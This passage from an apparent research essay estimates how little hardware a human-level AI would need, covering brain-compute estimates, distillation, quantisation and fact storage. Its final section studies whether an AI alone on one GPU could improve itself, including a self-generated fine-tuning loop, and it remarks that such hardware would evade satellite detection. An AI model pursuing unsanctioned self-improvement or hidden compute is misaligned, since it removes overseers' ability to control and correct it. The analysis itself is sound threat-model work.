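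Neither correction changed his 75%, because he had already left a wide margin for error, but the first affects how much hardware is needed. A 100 GB mind would not fit in the 24 GB of an RTX 4090 or the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. Even with enough memory, an RTX 4090 could read through it only ten times a second. The claim about a single gaming card therefore now depends on the true figure being well below the new ceiling. A single server chip would still be enough, since 100 GB fits easily on a Rubin.

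### The objection that GPUs are not like brains

In a detailed reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter accepts his estimate of 10¹⁴ spikes per second but not his conclusion. A GPU gets near its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Most of the possible connections between nearby neurons don't exist, so a GPU that represents the brain's wiring as a full grid has to process a zero for each missing connection. The commenter estimates that the grid would have 10¹⁵ entries, so updating it 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

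The same commenter thinks memory bandwidth is the tighter limit. A single mind, like a language model with a single user, uses each stored number about once each time it reads it from memory. At roughly one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second require 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 can move 10¹² bytes per second. The mind would need about 100 of these cards, or about 56 of the faster RTX 5090s.

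Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written several essays on the brain's efficiency, makes a similar case in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ sparse operations per second are worth perhaps 10¹⁶ on a GPU. This is a tenth of the commenter's figure, so the conversion is very rough. He puts the brain's memory capacity at about 10 TB, which would fill 313 RTX 5090s or 35 Rubins. On his numbers, memory would limit a machine long before arithmetic did. Byrnes showed Cannell a draft of his post and became slightly less confident after reading the criticism.

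### Does the number of synapses matter?

Both sides could agree that an adult's knowledge would compress into far less than 10 TB. They disagree about whether a mind can work from the compressed version or whether thinking requires the full capacity implied by the number of synapses.

The commenter argues that compact storage requires extra computation. For example, a neural network can store a 3D scene in very little space, but it must use all its parameters to compute a single point. A much larger lookup structure can find the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain's huge number of synapses reduces the computation it needs, and a mind compressed into 10 GB will need far more arithmetic to run.

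Byrnes replied that the brain should then get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. He compared this with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds, which takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP at his upper figure. If the two do a similar amount of thinking, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient. The commenter got roughly equal figures from different assumptions, and added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text.

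That last point may be the most important, because it suggests that the extra synapses are for learning quickly. It also fits Byrnes's second correction. He expects the spare capacity to matter for less than 1% of the brain's operations, so a machine could mostly ignore it. But he also thinks that an AI at this level must keep learning as it works, and that people's main advantage over AI is their ability to figure out things they don't already know. An AI that discarded its spare capacity might lose that ability. It also couldn't easily keep the spare capacity on a cheap disk. At one byte per operation, even 1% of 10¹⁴ operations would need 10¹² bytes per second, a hundred times the read speed of a good solid-state drive.

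If the critics are right, running one human-level mind takes dozens or hundreds of gaming cards. At German prices in September 2026, 56 RTX 5090s would cost about €290,000 and 313 about €1.6 million. A private person couldn't normally own that much hardware, but a medium-sized company could, and the hardware would be far too small to show up in satellite images.

The two sides disagree more about how much computation it would take to create such a mind. Byrnes notes that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, twenty years come to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do that in just under five years at its peak rate, or a Rubin in six months. Cannell estimates 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on GPUs, which would take one Rubin 8 to 800 years.

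### Much lower and much higher guesses

Yudkowsky's guess is by far the lowest. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence that ran at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though its movements might be clumsier. He thought human programmers might manage it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

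Byrnes found no written argument for these claims and thinks the 286 has too little memory, since it can address at most 16 MB. A person probably needs more knowledge than would fit in that, and the chip is too slow to work out the missing parts whenever it needs them. Vision would also be a problem, because a 640 × 480 video at 30 frames per second has over nine million pixels per second, while a 286 carries out only one or two million instructions per second.

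In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky gives a general reason to expect big savings in hardware. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence each second and neurons only about a hundred, so some tasks that need a great deal of computation in a brain should need little on a chip. Cannell answers that a modern chip has around 100 billion transistors and leaves nearly all of them idle if it does one thing at a time. The strongest AI systems do many things in parallel, as brains do.

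Forecasters have tended to guess high. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power a system with human-level intelligence would need to run at about human speed. Their median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s when Byrnes wrote his post, and it later fell to 1.1 × 10¹⁷, according to the question's page, *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of the forecasts running from 3.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹⁹. The forecasts are also weak evidence about the minimum, because the question is about a system that somebody has built, and early systems may be very inefficient.

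The table puts these figures on one scale. It counts chips by peak arithmetic alone and ignores memory.

| Estimate | Operations per second | RTX 5090s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 286 | about 10⁶ | far below 1 | far below 1 |
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | about 10⁸ | far below 1 | far below 1 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.24 | 0.03 |
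| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹⁵ | 2.4 | 0.25 |
| Cannell, GPU equivalent | 10¹⁶ | 24 | 2.5 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 240 | 25 |
| Metaculus, median | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 260 | 28 |

### Is science like chess?

Chess is the best-known case in which the hardware needed for a mental skill fell steeply. In 1997 Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat Garry Kasparov. Eleven years later Deep Rybka 3, running on an ordinary four-core PC, was rated about 3,200 on a list of chess programs. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2,851, although ratings for programs and people are not strictly comparable. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists the progress of chess programs among the evidence about how machine intelligence might grow.

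Some of this came from faster chips, but much of it came from better programs. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, calculated that a modern version of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines today, would match Kasparov if it ran on a 486 PC from 1994. Such a PC did about 10⁸ operations per second. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, Kasparov's brain did ten million times as many, though not all of them were for chess. The brain's computation was therefore a very loose upper bound on what chess at his level requires. If the computation needed for science could be cut by the same factor, it would fall from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 10⁸, roughly the speed of Yudkowsky's home computer from 1995.

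Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes quotes, took this possibility seriously. He argued that a program can beat people at chess with much less computation than an insect's brain performs, even though people used to think chess drew on all of a player's intelligence. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano was sure that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he didn't know how much better. He could imagine a mind no smarter than a crow's easily outdoing people at science if it were designed for science.

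Cannell thinks board games are a special case because a tiny program can predict everything that happens on a Go board. A network that plays Go therefore soon stops benefiting from extra size, and most of a human brain is wasted on the game. He sees no such limit on useful size for the real world, which is much more complicated. A commenter objected that AI has also reached superhuman level at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go, and asked how complicated a task must be before the brain's size becomes an advantage.

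Cannell is probably right that knowledge takes up memory however clever the program is. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a chemist has to know thousands of facts that nobody could work out from first principles. He is less convincing when he argues that programmers soon reach the limits of any machine. His evidence is video games, where the best programmers did so within a few years of each new generation of hardware. But in chess, the 486 could have run a program of world-champion strength in 1994, and people took about two decades to write one.

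### Knowing that it is possible and knowing how

Chess programmers could test every change by playing thousands of games, but science has no equally quick test. Byrnes's comparison to AlphaZero has the same problem.

Carlsmith distinguishes the computing power a task requires from the computing power needed by a system that engineers or a training process could actually find. Although the brain is evidence about what the task requires, what people build depends on the needs of the systems they can find. Byrnes thinks that if his own estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

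His pocket calculator example shows the same difficulty. Only someone who knows that the calculator is multiplying can use the laptop's shortcut. Anyone else would have to copy the transistors, and even copying isn't possible for the human brain, because nobody has mapped a whole one in enough detail. Training a large network avoids this problem because it can produce a working program that nobody understands, but the training requires a cluster.

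## What a model keeps and loses when it is made smaller

Once a cluster has trained a capable model, engineers can often move much of its ability into a smaller one by distillation (training the small model on the large one's outputs), or shrink the file by quantisation (storing the model's weights with fewer bits). These methods are much of the reason a gaming card can now run a useful model. They preserve some things better than others, though. A model a tenth the size of another may reason almost as well but know far fewer facts.

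### Soft targets

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). They noted that many insects have one body for feeding and a very different one for travelling and breeding, and suggested that AI developers should likewise use one model for learning and another for everyday work. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

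Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "He spread butter on his", and only three words are possible: toast, bagel and bicycle. The training text has "toast". Ordinary training therefore sets a target of 100% for toast and zero for the others, as if bagel and bicycle were equally wrong. A teacher that has already learned English can supply a better target. It computes a score *z* for each word, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

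probability of word *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Higher values make the probabilities more even:

| Word | Teacher's score | Ordinary target | Soft target, *T* = 1 | Soft target, *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 5 | 100% | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| bagel | 3 | 0% | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| bicycle | −1 | 0% | 0.2% | 12.2% |

The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training changes each of its scores in proportion to the difference between the teacher's probability and its own. If the student gives toast 40%, bagel 20% and bicycle 40% at *T* = 4, its scores for toast and bagel go up and its score for bicycle goes down. The ordinary target would have lowered bagel's score too. The higher temperature helps because a probability as small as 0.2% has almost no effect on training, so without it the student would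 learn little about which unlikely words are more likely than others. After training, the student uses *T* = 1.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their large network misclassified 67 of them. A network with about half as many parameters misclassified 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when soft targets were added to the training. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After one adjustment to its tendency to output "3", it correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the large network's probabilities, used as soft targets, included information about which other digits looked a bit like a 3.

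### Learning from written reasoning

Soft targets require the teacher's probabilities, but a simpler method needs only its text. The teacher solves many problems and writes out its reasoning, and the student learns to predict those solutions word by word, like any other text.

In the best-known example, from January 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the 671-billion-parameter R1 to generate most of 800,000 training examples, then trained six smaller open-weight models on them. The scores below are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt.

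| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

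The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of the teacher's mathematics score with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student, which would run on a phone, scored 28.9% in mathematics, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a small model could learn the same skills without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After more than 10,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. In earlier experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, reinforcement learning gave no meaningful improvement, and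 the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer.

Despite those failures, at least one small model has learned this way. A 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics scored 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored much higher, at 55.5%.

All of these students had already been trained before distillation. Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some 260 years on an RTX 5090. Distillation took far less computation. If the 800,000 examples average 5,000 tokens (a guess), training a 7-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single Rubin has enough memory for this and could do it in half a day at its peak rate.

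### Letting the teacher grade the student

A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions has trouble when it makes a mistake. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that the student learns in situations the teacher tends to get into, which may differ from those the student gets into itself. A good teacher rarely makes a beginner's mistake early in a solution, so its solutions rarely show how to recover from one.

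In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher grades every token. A common grade is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student chose a token it had given a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 1%, the grade is ln(0.01 / 0.5) ≈ −3.9, and training makes that choice less likely. When the two probabilities are similar, the grade is close to zero. Reinforcement learning usually gives one grade for the whole attempt, without identifying where it went wrong.

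*Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that distilling Alibaba's Qwen3 models took about a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning would have taken, and produced better models. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that reaching 70% on AIME 2024 took 1,800 GPU hours. One GPU of the same kind would need 75 days, if it had enough memory for both the teacher and the student. Developers also use distillation to combine skills. For example, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers.

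On-policy distillation doesn't always work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The student and teacher must think in compatible ways, and the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already seen in training, not just score higher. It is also unclear how well the method works for very long tasks.

### When a teacher helps

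Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran what they believed was the largest controlled study of distillation, *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They used soft targets on ordinary web text, with teachers and students ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and measured how well each student predicted new text.

In distillation, a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model. "Distillation Scaling Laws" found that the teacher's size affects the student only by changing the teacher's loss, which measures its error in predicting text. Improving the teacher improves the student up to a point. Beyond that, the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher, a problem known as the capacity gap. A student can sometimes beat a weaker teacher, but given enough text and compute, ordinary training always catches up with distillation.

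The most relevant finding for minimal hardware is about cost. With the rules of thumb from earlier, the total is roughly:

FLOP = 6 × *N*ₛ × *D*ₛ + 2 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₛ + 6 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₜ

The terms give the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ are the sizes of the student and teacher, and *D*ₛ and *D*ₜ are the numbers of tokens each is trained on. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter student is trained on a trillion tokens with Llama 3 70B as its teacher. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, and running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³. Training the teacher took 6.3 × 10²⁴, 150 times as much as training the student.

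When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute, including what the teacher needed, training a teacher for just one student always produced a worse student than using the same compute to train the student directly. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

This is compatible with DeepSeek's results because the two studies trained their students on different data. Anyone can collect ordinary web text, so a teacher only makes learning from it faster. DeepSeek's students learned from long worked solutions written by R1, which were rare until large models produced them.

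### The strongest small models of late 2026

The research company Artificial Analysis tests models and combines the results into a single scale. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave these scores, each for the model's best setting:

| Model | Parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 303 |
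| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion, 4 billion per token | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 254 |

The 4-bit weights of every model in the table would fit on an RTX 5090. K2 Horizon 7B scores higher than Gemma 4, which was a leading small model in April and has more than four times as many parameters.

Some of this ability comes from long reasoning. Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 when it answers directly and 303 when it reasons at length first. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model takes nearly 29 minutes per task when it reasons at length, almost twice the median for comparable models.

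Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about six months older. The small model scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, while Opus scored 53.4%. It was slightly behind on GPQA-Diamond, with 89.2% to Opus's 91.3%, and further behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard and often obscure academic questions, with 30.8% to 40.0%. Developers choose which test results to publish, and the Opus score on SWE-bench Pro comes from a different test setup, so the comparison probably favors Qwen's model slightly.

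### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation is much easier than distillation because it needs little or no training. The usual method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. At 4 bits there are 16 possible values, so a block with weights from −0.8 to 0.7 might use steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.34 then becomes 0.3. The error in each weight is large, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the network adds up thousands of products.

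Files are somewhat larger than simple arithmetic implies because they also store the scales and keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) ran a 4-bit version of that model that took 16.8 GB, down from 55.6 GB, which is just under five bits per parameter.

The loss is hard to detect at 8 bits. Eldar Kurtić and colleagues ran over half a million evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025). They found no loss with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of 1 to 3% with 8-bit integers. Storing only the weights at 4 bits did about as well as using 8-bit integers, which fits the small loss estimated earlier for laptop models.

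Short tests can miss larger losses. In 2025 Anmol Mekala and colleagues tested quantised models on tasks with long texts. The average loss was only about 0.8% at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it was as much as 59% for some combinations of model, method and task. This matters for an AI that has to work alone for hours, because its record of what it has done is a long text.

Most models get noticeably worse below 4 bits per weight. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Ruikang Liu and colleagues quantised DeepSeek's distilled students and found that 4-bit weights caused almost no loss of accuracy. Lower precision risked serious losses, which depended on the model's size and the difficulty of the problem. Developers can do better by training a model for low precision from the start. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) limits each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits. It has two billion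 parameters, uses 0.4 GB of memory and performs about as well as ordinary models of its size. Training it still required higher-precision copies of the weights, so the method reduces the memory needed to run a model but not to train one.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

Quantisation has an absolute limit, since a 13.5 GB file can't hold more than 13.5 GB of information. Researchers have tried to measure how close a network can get to that limit.

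In a study from their series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. The models could store about 2 bits of fact per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

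John Morris and colleagues measured a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random sequences, which a model can only memorise because they have no patterns to learn. Their figure is closer to a measure of raw storage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could use.

For a model with 27 billion parameters, these estimates give the following ceilings:

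| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 12.2 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 6.8 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 3.4 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.4 GB |

This is a lot of knowledge. A date of birth within the past century takes about 15 bits to store, since it is one of about 36,500 days, so even 6.8 GB could hold around 3.5 billion of them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 7 billion parameters would be enough for all of English Wikipedia plus textbooks. The two higher figures are also close to the 10 GB that Byrnes first estimated for everything a person's cortex has learned.

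Real models store much less than this, probably because most facts appear in ordinary training text a few times rather than a thousand. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing in low-quality text could greatly reduce how many useful facts a model stored. If real models are far from full, that would also explain why rounding to 4 bits does little damage in most tests, even though it cut the capacity of the full models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment by about two-thirds.

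In principle, a developer could fit far more facts into a small model by repeating each one often enough during training. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, since the number of facts stored in open models of a given size has barely risen over the years.

### Facts, reasoning and long tasks

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 at a medium setting both score 42 on a general index of ability. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 scores −10 and Qwen3.5 27B scores −42. Artificial Analysis adds that more reasoning can't close this gap, which makes sense because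 a model can't deduce facts like the name of a minor court case.

The score also depends on whether a model declines to answer when it would be wrong, so the share of right answers is a better measure of knowledge. Larger models still do better on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling answered 40% of the questions correctly, while Inkling Small, which has less than a third of the parameters, answered 31%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that even the best result on a harder version of the test, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, is only 68%.

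The table shows these results alongside scores for reasoning and long tasks. The Inkling reasoning scores are from The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. The rest compare Qwen3.8 27B with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, using Qwen's published figures.

| Test | Mainly measures | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Scientific reasoning | Inkling Small, 89% | Inkling, 87% |
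| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | Inkling Small, 32% | Inkling, 30% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall of facts | Inkling Small, 31% | Inkling, 40% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | Qwen3.8 27B, 61.7% | Qwen3.8-Max, 67.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | Qwen3.8 27B, 73.0% | Qwen3.8-Max, 86.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | Qwen3.8 27B, 42.2% | Qwen3.8-Max, 56.6% |
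| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole program | Qwen3.8 27B, 42.3% | Qwen3.8-Max, 55.9% |

The smaller Inkling model did slightly better than the larger one on reasoning. It still has 276 billion parameters, but its 4-bit weights would fit on one Rubin GPU. On agent tasks, the larger Qwen model leads the smaller one by 6 to 14 points.

Long tasks are harder for small models, probably because errors accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts. At 98% per step, that falls to 13%. A difference in accuracy that barely shows on a single exam question can therefore greatly change how often a long task succeeds. Both models would succeed more often than these figures suggest, because an agent can notice and fix some of its mistakes, but a weaker model is probably worse at that too.

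However, the gap on long tasks doesn't look permanent. Qwen3.6 27B scored 13.3% on DeepSWE, and Qwen3.8 27B, released four months later at the same size, scored 42.2%. If factual recall stays as flat as it has been, small models will keep catching up on skills that developers can train through practice, but will still lag in remembering facts.

### Can search replace stored facts?

A model doesn't need to store facts in its parameters if it can look them up. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 30.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, using only its 671 billion parameters. In 2025 the company Menlo Research reported 83% for Jan-nano, a model with 4 billion parameters that could search the web. For questions like these, a search tool helps far more than extra parameters. The tool can also work offline, since the compressed text of English Wikipedia is about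 25 GB and fits on any modern PC.

Search works less well when the model lacks the knowledge to form the right query. A chemist who has read about a side reaction may recognise it in an unexpected result, whereas someone who has never heard of it wouldn't think to search for it. Searching also takes time, and the retrieved text takes up space in the model's key-value cache, which has little room to grow on a gaming card.

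So search probably removes most of a smaller model's disadvantage on isolated facts, and less of it on work that draws on many facts at once. It is hard to say how much less, because most published comparisons test either recall without tools or whole tasks that depend on more than knowledge.

### A reasoner with seven million parameters

If facts take up most of a model's space, a model that needs none could be very small. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More*. It has about 7 million parameters, which take up 14 MB at 16 bits each, less than the million-line program used earlier to represent a seed AI.

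The network has only two layers, but it makes up for its small size with more computation by using them repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer and then repeats the process, for up to 16 rounds in training.

The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, scored about 16% and 1%. Training took around three days on four H100s, which together have roughly the computing power of one Rubin. One person could therefore have created this model on minimal hardware, without a large model for it to learn from.

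This is good evidence that some kinds of reasoning need very little storage, as chess programs had already suggested. But the model solves only the type of puzzle it trains on, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions for Sudoku, mazes and ARC. It can't read a sentence, write a program or rent a server. For ARC, the training data included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, in about a thousand altered versions, so the model has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle. The large models it beat had no such training, and others soon overtook it, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 the following month.

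The idea of reusing layers may matter more than the model itself. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, a general language model released in November 2026, also passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Artificial Analysis gives it 20 on its current index, the same score as Qwen3.8 27B. Looping can reduce how many parameters a general model needs for reasoning, but it doesn't provide the knowledge of language and the world that the model gets from trillions of tokens of text.

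### A student needs a teacher

Distillation works only if a stronger model already exists and the student's developer can use it. An open-weight teacher is easy to use, because the developer can read its full probabilities and doesn't have to own the hardware to run it. At the $3 per million tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for Qwen3.8 27B, 4 billion tokens of worked solutions would cost about $12,000, roughly the price of two RTX 5090s.

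The strongest models are harder to learn from because their developers keep the weights secret, often hide the full reasoning and forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Some of the models' knowledge spreads anyway. Guo and colleagues wrote that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek hadn't added them deliberately.

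A person with one server chip could therefore take a small open-weight model and teach it much of what a larger open-weight model can do, but both models would originally have been trained on clusters. A student model also gains less as it approaches its teacher's level. Guo and colleagues thought that going beyond human intelligence might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

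Distillation can make a small program capable only if somebody has already built a better one to act as its teacher. The program that early writers imagined would have had no teacher, because it was supposed to be the first of its kind.

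## Can an AI improve itself without a cluster?

An AI alone on one machine, with no better model to learn from, would have to improve itself. A seed AI does this by changing some of its source code, restarting, and then either keeping the change or restoring the old code.

A trained model can't edit its weights line by line like this, but it has several other ways to change itself, at very different costs:

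| What the model changes | Example | When the change helps | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software around it | Better instructions, tools or notes | At once | The machine it already runs on |
| The code that runs the weights | Faster calculations on the GPU | At once, but mainly in speed | The machine it already runs on |
| The weights, slightly | Training on a few thousand examples | Within hours or days | One GPU |
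| The training text | Better filtering, or new worked solutions | After the next training run | Little to prepare, a cluster to use in full |
| The training code | A new learning method | After the next training run | Little to write, a cluster to use in full |

Rewriting the training code looks most like what a seed AI does, but the new code helps only a successor to the model that wrote it, and only if somebody trains that successor.

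### Changes that need no new model

Better software around a trained model can greatly improve its performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of prompting, added tools and light extra training. It found that a single such innovation often improved performance on a particular type of task as much as training the model with five times the compute, and occasionally as much as training it with a hundred times the compute.

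A model on a gaming card could find some of these gains by trial and error, but many are already public, and whoever installed the model probably used them. Some also make the model take longer to answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering improved them about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. But a model that writes ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as long on the same card.

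An AI can gain only limited speed by rewriting the code that runs its weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if such code already reaches 50% of the possible speed, it can only get twice as fast. Memory bandwidth limits an RTX 5090 to about 133 tokens per second for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A much smaller model can get around this limit by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass through its weights. This often doubles or triples the speed, but engineers have used it for years.

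### 770 years or one night

Suppose the 27-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a quarter of an RTX 5090's peak, would need 770 years to repeat it. The same card runs the finished model faster than anyone can read, so the model could write a better training program in an afternoon, but testing that program with a training run of the same size would take centuries.

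Even that assumes the training fits in memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training needs 432 GB, which is more than a Rubin has.

Light fine-tuning, a little extra training of a finished model, avoids both problems. The most common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. A network keeps its weights in large grids, and a grid of 5,120 by 5,120 has 26 million of them. LoRA adds two thin grids, one of 5,120 by 16 and one of 16 by 5,120, and multiplies them together to get a correction for the large grid. The thin grids have only 164,000 numbers, 0.6% of the large grid's total, so training has to update far fewer numbers. The frozen weights can stay at 4 bits each. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues used this combination to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on one 48 GB GPU.

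The table gives the time for three sizes of training job on the 27-billion-parameter model at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It uses the 6ND rule for all three, which slightly overstates the first two times because LoRA skips part of the calculation.

| Job | Tokens | FLOP | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune on 2,000 worked solutions | 10 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 hours |
| Fine-tune on 800,000 worked solutions | 4 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 75 days |
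| Full training | 15 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 770 years |

The model could even write the examples itself. At 133 tokens per second, generating ten million tokens takes about 21 hours. It could then discard solutions that fail an automatic check, such as programs that don't pass their tests, and train on the rest overnight. This is probably the closest a trained model on minimal hardware can get to the seed AI loop.

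The loop is a simple form of reinforcement learning. It needs tasks that a computer can check, and the model can't learn from a problem it never solves. It is also slow to produce large gains. Distilling a Qwen3 model until it scored 70% on competition mathematics took 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning takes about ten times as long, which is around two years on one GPU. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that the resulting model would still be worse than one that had learned from a larger model.

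### Do small experiments find large improvements?

An AI without the hardware for today's training methods could look for a method that needs less computing power. It would test ideas on tiny models, though the ones that work there might not work on large models.

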